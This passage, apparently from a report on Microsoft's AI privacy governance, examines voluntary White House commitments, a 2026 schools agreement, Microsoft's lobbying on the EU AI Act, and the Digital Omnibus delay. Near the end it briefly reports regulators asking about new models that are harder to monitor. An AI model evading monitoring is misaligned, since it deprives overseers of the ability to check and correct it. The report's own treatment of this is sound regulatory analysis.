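Brill made her commitments to organizations in the same month, and they concern those organizations' data, so the complaint doesn't contradict them. The complaint is more relevant to the Standard and Crampton's office, because Microsoft did not withdraw a consumer product after an employee warned about it. That warning resembles the Ethics and Society team's warning about Bing Image Creator.

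### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies also made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

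Microsoft got 22 of the 30 points, or 73.3 percent, which put it fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average was 53 percent. Microsoft tied for the best score on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. But it did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did so. Microsoft also did not get the point for sharing information with government, though it might now that it has testing agreements with the US and UK institutes.

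The scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would score zero on that question, and the researchers acknowledge that seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. They also scored generously in places, giving credit for a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Microsoft doesn't seem to have responded to the scores publicly. It was one of six companies that had told MIT Technology Review in 2024 how they were meeting the commitments, but those accounts were brief and self-reported.

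### The case against self-governance

The general objection to self-governance is that a company writing, applying and judging its own rules can make them easy, or make them strict and excuse itself when a launch is urgent. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can give the impression of significant action when nothing has changed. Without penalties or monitoring, a dishonest company can publish the same promises as an honest one.

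The best argument for voluntary measures is that outside reviewers are often slow and don't always know how to do the job. SLM had planned to study Copilot's effect on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped because its method didn't suit a general-purpose system. Microsoft's staff can review a product before outsiders see it, and can revise their rules faster than a legislature can. Voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches and work across countries with different laws. Wang and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

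This is a good argument for having internal rules, but not for relying on them alone. Microsoft had the Standard, a privacy office and Brill's assurance of compliance, yet it gave clearer explanations and limited how long it kept diagnostic data only after the Dutch buyers pressed it. Consumers have no organization like SURF to negotiate for them, so they depend much more on the law and on regulators such as the FTC.

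### The 2026 schools agreement

On September 9, 2026, more than a year after Brill retired, Smith announced that Microsoft had agreed to terms for its AI products in American schools with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. The agreement followed what Microsoft (2026) called "months of intense negotiations". The company had a commercial reason to agree. The two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had just paused student use of AI for a year, according to Gecker (2026) in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*.

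The text is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). It goes further than Brill's commitments in several ways:

- The company may not train or improve AI models on data from students or educators, even after removing names, except for narrow safety and security purposes.
- It must report a data breach to the school within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.
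- It must pay for a peer-reviewed study of how its products perform for different groups of students, with no say over the researchers or their findings.

The study concerns fairness and inclusiveness, which Brill's posts barely discussed. Only the academy and the AFT, not the schools, can enforce that requirement.

Most of the other protections are legally enforceable only if a district writes them into its own contract with Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. The district can then end the contract over a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, or seek damages. The academy and the AFT can also expel Microsoft from the standard and announce the expulsion, but not while the company is diligently working on a remedy. They can go to court at once if there is a risk of continuing serious harm.

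The "Third-Party Audits" in the agreement are independent certifications of the company's security, privacy and AI management. Microsoft must hold them or be working toward them by a target date. Certifiers check whether a company has sound procedures, but the agreement doesn't require an outsider to test whether Microsoft has kept student data out of training. The academy can instead ask for a yearly statement on this, signed by a senior Microsoft officer. The academy isn't a complete outsider either, because it trains teachers in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to K-12 Dive. As of September, Microsoft was the only company that had signed the agreement.

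The agreement lasts two years unless the parties renew it, and applies only to AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose productivity software, even if schools use it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the Dutch spent two years examining, appears to be such software, so it may fall outside the agreement, except for any features Microsoft makes specifically for schools. The main protections also don't cover de-identified telemetry, although Microsoft is not allowed to use it to train generative models or build student profiles.

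Josh Golin, a children's advocate, said the agreement put "an unfair burden on schools" and did too little to keep children safe, according to Common Dreams. He thought Congress and the states should already have passed industry-wide standards that state attorneys general and individuals could enforce in court. In 2019, Brill resisted letting individuals sue for damages.

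## The EU AI Act and the pace of AI regulation

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans nine practices, according to the European Commission, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or school. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, will require risk assessments, good data, activity logs and human oversight. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, while most other AI, such as spam filters, faces no new rules. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable or widely used enough to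 pose "systemic risks", its provider must also assess and reduce them.

### What Brill said from 2023 to 2025

In December 2023 Brill wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company supported "accelerating the development of appropriate guardrails" for AI. She named the EU AI Act and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI as examples of regulation moving forward, but didn't say what she thought of either. For specific proposals she pointed to a blueprint Microsoft had published that May. She also wanted privacy leaders in government, business and academia to work toward "harmonized regulations".

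Her second Copilot post, which Microsoft (2024) published in March, mentioned the Act again. She promised that the company would "comply with laws globally that govern AI" and would back this up in its contracts. The promise to comply adds little, since Microsoft has to obey the law anyway, but the contractual commitment is more useful because a customer can enforce it without waiting for a regulator to act.

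By May 2025 the Act's first bans had applied for three months, and its duties for general-purpose models were less than three months away. *The pace of innovation in tech has accelerated from years to months* (Nolan, 2025) reports Brill's remarks at a Fortune conference in Riyadh that month. She said governments were in a hurry partly because they felt they had "missed the boat on social media". She saw growing recognition of the need to "take a step back" and make sure companies "across the spectrum" could implement the laws, and added, "We want to enable startups." She also thought regulators were doing "not a bad job".

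Nolan mentions the EU AI Act just before these remarks, but Brill doesn't name it in the quoted remarks themselves. Her phrase "these laws" could refer to the Act, the many American state bills, or AI laws in general, so it would be wrong to quote her as calling for changes to the Act.

Much of what she said in Riyadh fits her earlier views. The word "appropriate" had left her room to object to particular rules, and she had worried about the burden on small firms since her Senate testimony in 2019. She didn't ask anyone to repeal or postpone a law. But after wanting governments to speed up in 2023, she wanted them to stop and check in 2025. The later advice also fits poorly with her argument in Washington State that legislators should pass basic protections first and strengthen them later.

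The most likely explanation is that Europe had no AI law in 2023, but by 2025 companies had to work out how to comply with one. If so, the change is one of emphasis, though a large one on how quickly to regulate.

Two years earlier, Smith had drawn the opposite lesson from social media. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, published in June 2023, he recalled that people had praised social media for spreading democracy during the Arab Spring, then learned five years later that it was also a weapon against democracy. He concluded that "governments will need to move faster." Both lessons could be right, because a government can regulate one technology too slowly and the next too hastily. But Microsoft used the same history to argue for speed before the law existed and for caution afterward.

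### Microsoft's formal position

Microsoft's public position on the Act has been steadier than that contrast suggests. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. About six months later, in an unsigned post on its EU policy blog, Microsoft supported the proposal's "vision and direction" but warned against "a too prescriptive approach".

The post gives the example of a restaurant that uses a text analysis service to look for praise in customer reviews, which carries little risk. The restaurant could then use the same service to scan job applications for keywords, which might unfairly deny someone a job. Microsoft said suppliers often can't see what customers do with their services. It wanted the Act to recognize a separate "deployer", the organization that puts a system to use, and to place responsibility with whoever is closest to the people affected. It accepted that suppliers should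 test and explain their systems.

The problem is real, but Microsoft's solution would also shift work to its customers, most of whom know much less about the software. Under the final Act, providers must document a high-risk system and manage its risks, and deployers must make sure that humans oversee it.

Smith's 2023 article applied Microsoft's five-point blueprint to Europe. He proposed building on government safety frameworks, requiring "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and giving separate duties to the companies that run data centers, make models and build applications. He also called for transparency, with more access for academics, and for partnerships between government and business. The blueprint included licenses for "highly capable" models, which Microsoft sells. Microsoft could afford to apply for a license much more easily than a startup could, so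 this proposal fits poorly with Brill's later wish to help startups.

In January 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's first bans took effect, Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* that the company was building its products to comply and would help customers do the same. That day Microsoft also asked the EU to clarify what developers must do to stop customers from breaking the rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). It had good reason to ask, because an employer could break the rules by using a general-purpose tool to read its workers' emotions, and fines under the Act go up to 7 percent of a company's global revenue.

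Microsoft has since written the Act's bans into its internal Restricted Use Policy, which employees must consult before they develop or deploy an AI system. It has also changed its contracts to prevent improper use, according to Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*. This is better than pure self-governance because legislators set the limits and the company applies them through its own rules.

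### Lobbying on general-purpose AI

Microsoft was less welcoming in its lobbying than in Smith's article. Most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and obtained documents through freedom of information requests. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) argues that pressure from US technology companies led the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to put off regulating general-purpose AI. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft wrote in an open letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council in late 2022, that it saw "no need" for the Act to have a section on general-purpose AI.

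ChatGPT made that position hard to maintain. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes the lobbying over the next year. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", an approach that would have left most of the duties to companies that build on a model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that members of Microsoft's ethics team pressed her that month for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. During the final negotiations, the company sent national governments detailed requests. The table compares the main ones with the outcomes.

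| Microsoft's request | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No separate section on general-purpose AI | 2022 | The Act has separate duties for these models |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | September 2023 | Providers must publish a summary of training data and have a copyright policy |
| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video | September 2023 | The rules also cover chatbots and some published text |
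| No references to independent experts in the rules for foundation models | September 2023 | Providers mostly vouch for themselves, but the EU can evaluate models |
| Duties only for the most capable models | October 2023 | All providers have basic duties, and the riskiest models have more |

Microsoft lost more of these disputes than it won. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the big companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the requirements, but the negotiators hadn't yet agreed on a final text. The industry did defeat an earlier proposal to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default, with help from some conservative members of Parliament who also disliked the idea. Later in the year France, which hoped to build up its own AI company, Mistral, opposed strict duties for the models.

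Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI from January to mid-October 2023, including 185 with companies and trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and only 12 with civil society groups. Officials heard industry's account of the technology far more often than civil society's, though these figures don't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

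One of Corporate Europe Observatory's accusations, that Microsoft had inside information, is weak. Smith had publicly proposed duties focused on "highly capable" models in June 2023, so the company didn't need a leak to ask on October 13 for duties only on the most capable models. The group treats that request as clear evidence of inside information because it came four days before the public learned that negotiators were considering a special tier for those models.

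Microsoft's request on transparency is more damaging. In June, Smith wrote that Microsoft fully supported requiring AI providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In September, the company wanted the transparency rules to cover only "image, audio and video", which Corporate Europe Observatory reads as an exemption for chatbots. The quoted phrase is short, so Microsoft may have meant only the labels on AI-generated content. If the group is right, Microsoft was trying to avoid a legal duty that its president had publicly endorsed and that Brill promised Copilot users the company would meet anyway.

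Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the papers to Microsoft, not to Brill. But Manatt credits her with overseeing the company's AI regulatory strategy, and if she already had that role in 2023, she shares some responsibility for the papers. The request to drop independent experts is hard to reconcile with her praise in 2019 for a bill that opened facial recognition to independent tests.

### The code of practice

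The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it another way.

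According to CIO Insider, Smith said that month, "I think it's likely we will sign," though he still had to read the documents. Microsoft had signed by July 31, as Brill was leaving the company, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported that Microsoft was one of 26 early signatories, along with Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

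Since the legal duties apply to every provider, signing the code added less to Microsoft's obligations than it might seem. The code still binds the company more tightly than the White House commitments did, because a regulator can now impose fines for breaching the duties that the code explains.

Critics think the companies had already softened the text. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, covered a Corporate Europe Observatory report on how the companies pressured the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta later refused to sign, which suggests that it didn't get everything it wanted.

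### The Act after the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, six months after Brill spoke in Riyadh, the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It made five main changes:

- The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, they will start in August 2028, a year later than planned.
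- Companies must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, where the original Act required them to ensure it.
- Some relief for small firms, including simpler technical documentation, now extends to somewhat larger ones.
- The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gets more power over systems built on them.
- A new ban, starting in December 2026, covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

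The official reasons are mostly practical. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. This made the burden "heavier than expected", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

That supports Brill's advice to check whether companies could implement the laws. But her concern for startups justifies only some of the changes. Simpler documentation helps small firms directly, while the delay helps companies of every size, including Microsoft and customers who use its products for hiring. Job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the protections.

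Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces the Commission's proposals, which also covered the General Data Protection Regulation, to the demands of large technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer such criticism, invited Microsoft to respond, but it did not (*Microsoft did not respond*). Lobbying can't be the whole explanation for the delay, because the standards were late, but companies may also have wanted it.

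The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The transparency rules also began to apply that month, so EU law now requires Copilot to disclose that it is AI, as Brill had promised it would.

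*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to use all its powers, including removing models from the market. They also want it to be able to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations.

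### Who should teach the regulators

Brill thinks companies should do much of the work of explaining AI to regulators. She wrote in December 2023 that AI developers had an important role in helping privacy regulators understand the technology. In her June 2025 interview with Bloomberg Law, she called this "one of the most important things" a chief privacy officer can do, because it is very hard to write rules or investigate cases without that understanding. Her example was Microsoft's talks with EU regulators about complying with the Act.

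When Brill was at the FTC, she felt that the agency was a year or two behind the companies. She thought regulators had since narrowed the gap to six months or a year, but that more now happens in that time. The FTC hired its first chief technology officer while she was there, and she agreed that such staff help, but she thought a company would always know its own product best.

Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC who later ran California's privacy agency, agreed that regulators need to understand the technology but objected to getting that understanding from industry. He told Bloomberg Law that in-house experts can see past "the narrow lens of a few powerful firms with the means to lobby". He thought relying on companies would skew regulators' understanding and encourage "technological determinism", the belief that technology will develop in a certain way whatever society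 decides.

Ian Barlow, a lawyer at Wiley Rein and a former FTC policy official, took a position between them. He thought companies could help, but would be most effective if they engaged with "transparency and details" and explained early on how they were developing and using a technology, before the agency's leaders had decided what to do.

Microsoft's restaurant example supports both Brill and Soltani. Legislators learned something true from it about how people use AI, but Microsoft's accompanying conclusion about who should carry the duties also suited the company. A regulator with its own experts could have accepted the point about how people use AI and questioned that conclusion.

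Barlow's condition is harder for Microsoft to meet. The company was slow to explain to the Dutch government's buyers how Copilot handled personal data. The buyers weren't regulators, but they were asking for the kind of detail Barlow had in mind.

Brill is right that no agency will know a product as well as the company that made it. But this is a better reason to let regulators demand information than to rely on companies to volunteer it. The AI Office can now require technical documentation and test a model itself, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that testing. The Commission also plans to expand Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market, and expects this to be operating by 2027.

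Since leaving Microsoft, Brill has both helped companies deploy AI responsibly and advised government leaders on how to regulate advanced technology, according to her Harvard biography. She also leads a program at the Ditchley Foundation in Britain to help create an international forum on digital sovereignty, meaning countries' control over the technology and data they depend on. Many governments worry about depending on American cloud companies, and Microsoft, her first consulting client, is one of the largest. Soltani's objection therefore applies to her advice too, and officials who take it should know which companies are paying her.
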